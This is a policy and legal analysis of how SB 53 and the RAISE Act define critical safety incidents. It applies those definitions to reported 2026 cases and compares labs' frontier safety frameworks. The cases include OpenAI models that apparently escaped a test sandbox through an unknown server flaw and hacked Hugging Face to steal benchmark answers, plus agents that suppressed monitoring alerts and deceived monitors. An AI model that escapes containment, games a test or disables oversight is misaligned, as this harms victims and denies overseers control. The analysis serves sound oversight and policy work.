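SB 53 and the RAISE Act use "catastrophic risk" for what a model might do and "critical safety incident" for things that have already gone wrong. Both laws require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. California lists four kinds, and New York's list is the same in substance.

| Trigger | Harm that must already have occurred |
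|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| The "materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Some harm, probably a catastrophic amount |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must happen in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

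The fourth trigger doesn't apply to deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. It is the only one of the four that can apply before anyone is harmed.

A single injury, even a minor one, is enough to meet the harm requirement of the first and third triggers. If a model running a warehouse robot ignored an order to stop and broke a worker's wrist, the developer would have to report it. Neither trigger would apply if the model ignored the order and erased a company's records instead, however valuable they were.

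It is less clear how much harm the second trigger requires. On the natural reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when the catastrophe happens, so the harm must meet the size test. But the trigger refers only to "harm", and a court reading SB 53 liberally might count a smaller harm from a danger that could have been catastrophic. If a model helped someone make a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but a quick quarantine limited the toll to 12, the developer would have to report those deaths under the broader reading but not the natural one. The broader reading suits a warning system much better, but it strains the word "materialization".

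SB 53's whistleblower chapter repeats the list of critical safety incidents with different wording. In California's *Labor Code section 1107*, the first trigger also covers access to weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". All four triggers, like the rest of the chapter, apply to foundation models of any size. Weights are valuable property, so stealing them could easily count as a critical safety incident under the Labor Code even when the developer has no duty to report the theft. The September 2025 amendments removed property damage from the reporting definition, and legislators may have overlooked the Labor Code version.

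### The deadlines

A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly in plain language and state whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports. New York will allow only 72 hours, but its law was not yet in force at the time of the 2026 Hugging Face hack.

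SB 53 gives a developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The rule doesn't cover other events, even if they pose the same risk. Suppose a model seizes control of a hospital's network and its developer expects patients to start dying by the evening. If nobody is hurt yet and the model hasn't deceived its developer, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to call anyone. A responsible company would call anyway, but an emergency rule ought to cover this sort of case.

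### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, it disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems and that its security team had contained the attack. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release.

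OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well the models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and left off the safeguards it applies to public versions. The test environment had no direct internet access. The models could install software packages only through an internal server, but they found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and eventually reached a machine with internet access.

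They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, broke into its production systems and took the answers from a database. OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark and went to "extreme lengths" for a narrow goal. They also got into four accounts on other online services and used two of them to support the attack.

Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour independently.

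California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later gave an account more critical of OpenAI in a lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were escaping.

The two accounts also seem to differ on who noticed the attack. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to Bonta, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both could be true if the security team saw something odd but didn't understand it until Hugging Face contacted the company. This matters because SB 53's 15 days to report run from discovery, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time.

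### Applying the four triggers

All four triggers require a frontier model, and OpenAI's post doesn't give the amount of computation used to train either model. Even if both were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the hack clearly doesn't meet three of the triggers and probably doesn't meet the fourth.

The hack doesn't meet the first trigger because the models were looking for test answers, not weights, and nobody was hurt. Even if the prototype had copied its own weights to a server outside OpenAI, which would have been much more alarming, the company wouldn't have had to report it under this trigger until the copying led to an injury.

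The hack doesn't meet the second trigger because it did too little damage. It fits the listed routes well, since it was a cyberattack, no human was directing it, and the models had arguably evaded their developer's control. But rebuilding some machines and changing passwords costs far less than $1 billion.

Under the third trigger, the loss of control is easy to show, but it caused no death or bodily injury. If the models had broken into a hospital instead and delayed one patient's treatment, causing lasting damage to the patient's health, OpenAI would probably have had to report it.

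Whether the incident meets the deception trigger is much less certain. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them from the internet", so they did subvert OpenAI's controls, but they may not have used "deceptive techniques" to do it. Exploiting a software flaw is more like picking a lock than lying to a guard. Using stolen credentials is closer to deception, because the user pretends to be someone else. But the trigger requires deception of the developer, and the stolen credentials that OpenAI described in July helped the models get into Hugging Face.

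OpenAI could also argue that the exception for evaluations applies, since it had told the models to find complex ways to attack computer systems. This argument is weaker because the evaluation was designed to elicit attacks on practice targets, while the relevant behaviour is subverting OpenAI's own controls, which nobody had asked the models to do.

The hack would also have to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". If this means the hack itself made a catastrophe more likely, it hardly qualifies, because OpenAI shut the prototype down. If it means the hack revealed a greater danger than people had known about, the evidence is strong. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and wrote that it implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". The second reading is better, because a warning is useful mainly for what it reveals. A developer could still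 object that stealing test answers from an AI company falls far short of causing a billion-dollar loss.

So the argument that the hack isn't covered depends mainly on the word "deceptive", which has little to do with how dangerous the hack was. A model that broke out by tricking an engineer would fit the fourth trigger more easily than one that broke out by finding a flaw no human had found, although the second may be the more capable hacker.

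A later incident fits the trigger better. In the autumn, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had deployed these agents for internal use, so the exception for evaluations would be hard to invoke. But the trigger still requires deception, and an agent might switch off an alert without deceiving anyone. OpenAI could also argue that switching off an alert doesn't show an increased risk of catastrophe if there was no attack to hide.

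### Who thinks the law covered the hack

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The state's position fits the analysis above, although a court could disagree.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has been more cautious. On 7 December 2026, she introduced AB 1, a bill that would strengthen SB 53, in part by requiring developers to report incidents like those of the summer. Her office's announcement, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), calls it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face attack, met the threshold. As a result, she argues, much of what the public knows about these incidents comes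 from what AI companies chose to share.

These positions are compatible in practice. Even if a good lawyer could argue that the hack meets the fourth trigger, the developer first decides whether to report, and it has little reason to choose the reading that requires a report. If it decides not to, the state may never learn that the law might have required one.

Pho reports that Scott Wiener blames Governor Newsom for not going with the original draft, SB 1047. On this incident, Wiener has a good argument. SB 1047 would have treated a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a reportable incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. No one would have had to show injury or deception. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the hack raised that risk, but it would have had fewer ways to avoid reporting.

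In August, OpenAI also called for California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). It wanted the law to go beyond reporting and require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stricter cybersecurity rules for the whole development process. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

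One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal might help OpenAI keep its lead, since expensive safeguards are harder for smaller competitors to afford, and that it might also reassure regulators and investors after an embarrassing hack. The proposal could still be a good one even if all of this is true. Monitoring during development would address what went wrong in July, when models caused damage before their release. But without a broader reporting trigger, the company could learn of more incidents through monitoring and still have no duty to tell the state.

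### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Bonta's office began investigating OpenAI in September and served a subpoena by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A coalition of 15 states made similar demands, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

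The front page of his complaint cites two older California laws instead of SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The second law lets public officials act against a public nuisance, a condition that threatens the health, safety or property of many people. Local governments used the same doctrine against companies that had promoted lead paint, and in 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld their victory.

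Neither law requires 50 casualties or a billion-dollar loss, so both are useful for an incident that hurt nobody. But the state has to prove a deception or a public danger in court, months after the event, while a reporting rule would only have required OpenAI to describe what happened.

The financial penalties may also be smaller than under SB 53, which allows up to $1 million per violation. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. Courts can count many more violations when a company has misled the public. In 2022, a California appeals court left Johnson & Johnson owing about $302 million for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. But Bonta mainly wants an order making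 OpenAI change how it tests models. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Boone.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models.

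Parts of the complaint resemble SB 53's fourth trigger. Bonta writes that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". Proving this would establish much of what the trigger requires, but he would still have to connect the deception to catastrophic risk. He also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. If any of those policies are in the company's published frontier AI framework, breaking them could violate SB 53 even if the hack was not a reportable incident. The state can use the Unfair Competition Law to pursue violations of other statutes because that law covers unlawful practices.

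The complaint also shows how little the state had learned through official channels. Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports that, according to his office, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. That is at most about a third of the total. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but nobody outside the company can check.

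### Other incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face hack was unusually serious, but not the only one of its kind. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), the portal held aggregate data on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. SB 53 almost certainly wouldn't have required OpenAI to report it sooner, since it injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion.

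In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It also found that its agents had used the Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites in unexpected ways, though they saw only public information. The research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department site. Bonta alleges that a swarm of OpenAI's experimental agents also compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems.

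Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during testing, and Meta said one of its models had hacked another company. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. It guessed a password in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

OpenAI is therefore right that the problem isn't unique to it. But several of these cases came from tests run by the same security firm, Irregular. Meta's involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed, so the cases are not all independent evidence that AI models tend to escape. Some mainly show that companies gave capable hacking models more access than they realised.

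From what the companies have disclosed, none of these incidents clearly met any of the four triggers. The public learned of them because a company disclosed them voluntarily, a victim noticed or someone else asked. Google disclosed its hacks only after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. An incident that stays inside a company has no outside victim to notice it, so the public is least likely to hear about failures that happen before a model gets out.

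### Whether the state should hear about near misses

The argument for reporting harmless incidents is that the same failure often happens harmlessly before it causes a disaster. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so the mistake did no serious harm. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made much the same mistake, and part of the core melted. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors had understood the danger, but their warning hadn't reached the people running the plant.

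The same reasoning applies strongly to AI, because the people affected by a near miss can be very different from those a disaster would harm. An escape in which Hugging Face lost some machines could have warned a hospital or a cryptocurrency exchange of what was coming. If developers must report only after someone is hurt, the first report the state receives might be about the catastrophe that reporting was meant to help prevent. If the first annual summary from Cal OES, due in 2027, is nearly empty, readers could easily conclude that few incidents happened in 2026.

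A legal duty to report might have added little in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI published its account within about a week of Hugging Face's own disclosure, probably sooner than a 15-day deadline would have required. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long once it knew the cause. A reporting duty would do more good for incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed.

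The main worry about reporting near misses is the number of reports. Under US money laundering rules, banks and other financial firms must report suspicious transactions and risk penalties if they miss one, so they report almost anything. They filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could study closely. AI developers could behave the same way. If "loss of control" included every case of a coding agent ignoring an instruction and deleting the wrong file, Cal OES could receive more reports than it could read.

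The incidents of 2026 suggest that this is avoidable. If ten developers each reported 80 losses of control in a year, Cal OES would get 800 reports, or about two a day. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and its analysts still find patterns in them. The number of reports therefore doesn't justify ignoring cases as serious as the Hugging Face hack, though it is a good reason to define the reporting trigger carefully.

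Near misses of the wrong kind can mislead officials, even when there are few enough to review. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken comfort from falling injury rates. Those rates mostly measured slips, falls and similar accidents, which have little to do with whether a refinery will blow up. Similarly, officials might learn very little about catastrophe from counting every case of a chatbot disobeying instructions. The Hugging Face hack is a much better warning because it was an unsupervised cyberattack by models outside their developer's control, which is behaviour that the definition of catastrophic risk describes, and it differed only in the scale of the harm.

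Nuclear regulators deal with this by sorting reports after they arrive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how likely each serious event at a plant was to lead to reactor core damage, given what had already gone wrong, and studies those with a probability above one in a million. California couldn't copy this directly, because nobody can calculate such odds for an escaped AI model. Officials would need technical staff to judge the incidents instead. But they could compare incidents across companies, which no single developer can do.

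A broader duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. The deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models closely will have more to report. Aviation reduces this problem by keeping names confidential and often sparing people who report honest mistakes from penalties. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records law, but it offers no comparable protection from penalties. A near-miss rule would work better if a report couldn't easily be used as evidence against the company that filed it, though Bonta might not welcome that limit after his experience with OpenAI.

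### How the same definitions limit whistleblowers

When a company has no duty to report an incident, an employee may be the only remaining source of information about it. SB 53 protects some employees who speak up, but the same two definitions determine which employees are protected and what they can report.

The definition of a critical safety incident affects who qualifies as a "covered employee", because the employee's job must involve the risk of such incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible. An engineer who maintains the barriers around a test environment probably qualifies, because those barriers exist to stop models getting out, but a researcher on another team who sees a model's escape in the logs may not. The Labor Code's broader wording on stolen weights widens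 eligibility slightly, to include people whose job is to protect the weights from theft, even if a theft would injure nobody.

The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what a covered employee can safely disclose. The disclosure must concern either a specific and substantial danger resulting from such a risk or a breach of SB 53. If an OpenAI engineer had noticed in June 2026 that agents were slipping out of the test environment and wanted to tell the attorney general on the first ground, the engineer would have needed reason to think that the escapes could lead to a harm that met the size test. The engineer could have argued this, given how well the models could hack, but staking a career on that argument would have been frightening.

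The second ground would have been little help to the engineer. If the escapes weren't critical safety incidents, OpenAI broke no reporting rule by keeping them to itself, and the engineer would have had to find some other breach, such as a failure to follow the company's published framework. An incident that a company doesn't have to report is therefore also harder for an employee to disclose under SB 53.

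General warnings may not be protected either. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That catastrophe would be far larger than the size test requires, but a company could argue that the warning isn't specific because it doesn't identify a particular model, failure or victim. SB 53 also doesn't protect warnings made in a public letter or an interview with a journalist.

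Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and send those who do monthly updates on its response. This may be the most useful part of the chapter for someone worried about a near miss, because an employee needs only a good-faith belief. But the concern must still be about a danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53.

Oddly, the engineer might have been better protected by California's general whistleblower law than by SB 53, which was written for AI. The general law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to the government. Breaking into another company's computers is usually a crime, but computer crime laws generally require someone to act knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant the models to attack Hugging Face. The engineer might still have been protected,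 because an employee needs only reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

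## How AI companies apply the definition to their own models

Developers cannot measure catastrophic risk directly, because that would require experiments that might kill more than 50 people. Instead, they test what a model can do and estimate what harm might follow. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities "could pose" a catastrophic risk, but lets the developer choose them. Whether a model counts as dangerous therefore depends heavily on documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI wrote themselves.

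AI companies began writing safety policies for their frontier models before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies. The policies share the use of capability thresholds, which describe model abilities that would pose a severe risk and call for new safeguards.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it uses to comply with SB 53, describes how the company uses risk thresholds to decide whether to release a model. Staff work out how a model could contribute to a disaster and which abilities it would need. They then run tests that approximate those abilities, and bring in experts if the scores are high. Finally, they estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and hold the model back if that risk is too high. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it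 couldn't rule that out.

Every step involves judgement, so two companies could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out that SB 53 doesn't stop a company from declaring that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The company would have to publish that admission, but embarrassment is a weak substitute for a minimum standard. The big developers have done much better than this, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that their updated frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

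### Fifty deaths or thousands

OpenAI's framework nearly copies the statutory figures. It covers the risk of a model materially contributing to one incident with "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property losses. It doesn't mention serious injuries, so an attack like the Tokyo sarin release, which meets the law's threshold only because injuries count, would fall below these figures. The omission probably has little legal effect because OpenAI presents the figures as examples and says the document covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. But an employee who relied on the figures alone could dismiss a threat that the law counts.

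OpenAI also has an older, voluntary policy with much higher figures. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. When OpenAI (2026) announced its legal framework in May 2026, it said the older policy "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI also warns in the legal framework that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The higher figures therefore probably still apply to OpenAI's voluntary policy, while the statutory ones apply to its legal compliance.

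At the smallest numbers those words allow, 2,000 people and $200 billion, the voluntary standard's thresholds are 40 times the law's for casualties and 200 times the law's for dollar losses.

The gap may matter little for weapons, because a model that helps a beginner make a nerve agent could contribute to 60 deaths or 6,000, and no test can predict which. It matters more for theft. Stealing $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange would be catastrophic under SB 53 but is less than 1% of $200 billion, and a model might be able to do that long before it could cause damage on the larger scale.

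OpenAI lowered the severity figures in its legal framework but kept nearly the same capability thresholds. For example, the framework's middle tier for hacking repeats the "High" level in the 2025 policy almost word for word. That tier includes models that automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", so it would cover many models that could be used to rob banks.

Anthropic separates its legal and voluntary standards more openly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) generally uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". In a footnote, Anthropic declines to adopt SB 53's definition and leaves it to a separate compliance document. The policy's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which has caused more than 7 million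 reported deaths, about 140,000 times the statutory threshold of 50.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic published the separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025 and became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53.

Google DeepMind and Meta describe severity mainly by what a model could do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe risks" and identifies the capability levels at which they might arise. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from particular catastrophic outcomes and works back to the abilities that could produce them. Meta's original 2025 framework gave no casualty figure, but it included widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, which SB 53's single-incident rule mostly excludes.

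xAI's early figures were close to the law's. A draft it published in February 2025 called for stronger safeguards when a request posed a real risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Its August 2025 framework set pass marks for the model's behaviour. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. These numbers are easy to check, but they measure how often a model misbehaves rather than how much harm it could do. One answer in 20 might be enough for someone willing to ask 20 times.

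### Which dangers the frameworks cover

The companies often go further than SB 53 on hacking. The statute covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, whereas OpenAI's framework covers models that make human attackers more dangerous. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as interfering in elections, which the statute doesn't list. OpenAI wrote one document for both California and the European Union, which helps to explain the wider scope.

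OpenAI also specifies what to compare a model with, which SB 53 leaves open. For known biological and chemical threats, it compares the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Anthropic's baseline for new weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date stops the baseline from rising with each release, but it will become harder to apply because testers will struggle to find volunteers who work as people did in 2021.

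The companies differ more on loss of control and on automated AI research, meaning AI that does the work of building better AI. OpenAI combines the two and ranks models in three tiers:

- At Tier 1, a model completes complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests.
- At Tier 2, its work is broadly equal to a human expert's, and it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluations.
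- At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for those covering the risks of self-improvement. OpenAI's definition of loss of control also includes autonomous murder, assault, extortion and theft, which the statute lists separately.

Google DeepMind's April 2026 update combined misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) and AI research into a single risk domain, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis. The analysis generally praises the update but finds the new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement. Meta added loss of control to its framework in the same month. Anthropic has separate thresholds for misaligned models and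 automated research, and the research threshold is numerical.

| Company and document | Severity standard | Main risk areas | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, legal framework (May 2026) | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Cyber, CBRN, manipulation, loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy (July 2026) | Existential or globally destabilising harm | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, automated research | Threshold at double the normal pace of progress |
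| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | "Severe" risk, judged by capability levels | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, misalignment | Merged with misalignment |
| Meta (April 2026) | Specified catastrophic outcomes | Cyber, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | No separate domain |
| xAI (August 2025) | Large-scale violence and weapons of mass destruction | Malicious use, loss of control | No separate category |

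### From a test result to a safeguard

The link between definition and decision is clearest for weapons. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked volunteers to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out a dangerous level of help and released the model with stronger protections, called ASL-3. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them. These protections include filters that screen for dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways past the filters, and better security for the model's weights.

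Those scores bear mostly on one of the statute's five questions, whether the model contributes materially to the harm, though they also give some evidence of expert-level help. They can't show that an attack would cause more than 50 casualties. For that, Anthropic had to use its analysis of how such weapons work. The later laboratory trial of 153 novices suggested that someone with a good written plan is still far from having a working weapon. But releasing the model without the protections would have meant relying on the practical difficulties to stop everyone who tried.

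The decision was much less clear for Claude Mythos 5.2, whose system card Anthropic dated 9 November 2026. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traces how Anthropic applied its threshold for automated research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, and Anthropic writes in the card that Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to this. A model also meets the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that it could plausibly attribute largely to automation.

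Anthropic's policy explains the doubling with an example. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and make their methods three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that early signs suggested less than a twofold acceleration. METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In the policy's example, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold, a difference much too small to distinguish a safe company from a dangerous one. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

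Anthropic said in the system card that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are consistent because the card covered only Mythos 5.2. SB 53 lets a developer publish its risk assessments in a system card, but someone who read only this card could easily have missed the more important finding in the filing.

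Crossing the threshold calls for measures that Anthropic had already planned. The company intends to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks for misalignment and outside review of its reports. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

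Neither the threshold nor the pause came from SB 53. The statute doesn't list faster research among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, so it would count only if Anthropic could connect it to a harm the statute does list, such as a more capable model evading control.

Companies also consider the setting in which they release a model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the residual risk acceptable for deployment "within Meta AI", the company's own assistant. That finding wouldn't automatically cover publishing the model's weights, because Meta could then no longer monitor users or repair a failed safeguard.

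### Models used inside the company

A model can be dangerous before its developer releases it. An unreleased OpenAI prototype, for example, helped break into Hugging Face. A large developer's framework must cover internal use and models that get around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". The statute doesn't define "extensively" or make clear whether running a model through a hacking test counts as internal use.

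OpenAI's framework covers models the company has released and "in some cases" those it uses internally, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. This wording is loose enough that the company could decide an experimental model isn't one of those cases, even though such models may have the fewest safeguards. The statute has no general exemption for models that a company never plans to sell.

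Anthropic looks at internal use more closely. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an unreleased model as well as released ones and concludes that, for some kinds of misalignment, catastrophic harm is more likely to come from the company's own use of its models than from customers' use. That is reasonable, because a model that helps build its successor has opportunities that a customer's chatbot lacks, such as tampering with the successor's training or with the evidence the company uses to judge whether the successor is safe.

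The report argues for safety through a chain of claims made with different levels of confidence. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. These safeguards include automated monitoring of internal use, isolated test environments and code reviews. The argument therefore depends mostly on the belief that the models are well behaved, and the report acknowledges that the models might recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

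The public can read the unredacted parts of that report, but not the summaries of internal risk that large developers send to Cal OES. These must cover "any assessment" of such risk, but SB 53 doesn't specify what an assessment must contain or how often a company must make one, so the state depends on what each company commits to in its framework. The AGORA text doesn't expressly allow Cal OES to demand the full assessment behind a summary.

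Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, which makes sense because they might describe how to defeat a company's defences. However, the office's annual public report covers only critical safety incidents, and the provision that lets officials forward reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies doesn't mention the summaries. The state could therefore receive a warning about an unreleased model and not pass it on. Publishing a short anonymised account of how many models had evaded oversight, and how seriously, would inform the public better while revealing few secrets.

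### Disputes over whether companies follow their frameworks

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, but companies and their critics sometimes disagree about what a framework requires. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. The group argued that, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, this rating called for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

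OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said those safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and expert judgement indicated that the model lacked that ability. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading is reasonable on safety grounds, since a model that can't work alone for long has less chance to carry out a plan of its own. But the Midas Project had good reason to object to a company writing an ambiguous rule and then reading it in its own favour. California courts usually read an unclear contract against whoever drafted it. A safety framework isn't a contract, though, and a judge might hesitate to penalise a company over a sentence with two fair readings. SB 53 also excuses a false or misleading statement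 if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

The same dispute could be harder to bring now. Since May 2026, OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that satisfies SB 53, and much of the framework's language is flexible, such as its promise of "appropriate safety mitigations". Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary. A company that breaks a promise in a voluntary policy can argue that it hasn't violated the framework the law requires. The state could answer that the statute defines a frontier AI framework by its contents, so a company can't avoid the duty by giving the document another name.

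Separate documents do let a company set ambitious safety goals without risking a fine each time it falls short, and it might set weaker ones if every goal were binding. But it also has an incentive to put its firm promises where the law can't enforce them. Anthropic has loosened even its voluntary promises. It originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In the February 2026 rewrite, it separated its own plans from stronger recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the world may end up less safe. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, so it could pause in November without being obliged to.

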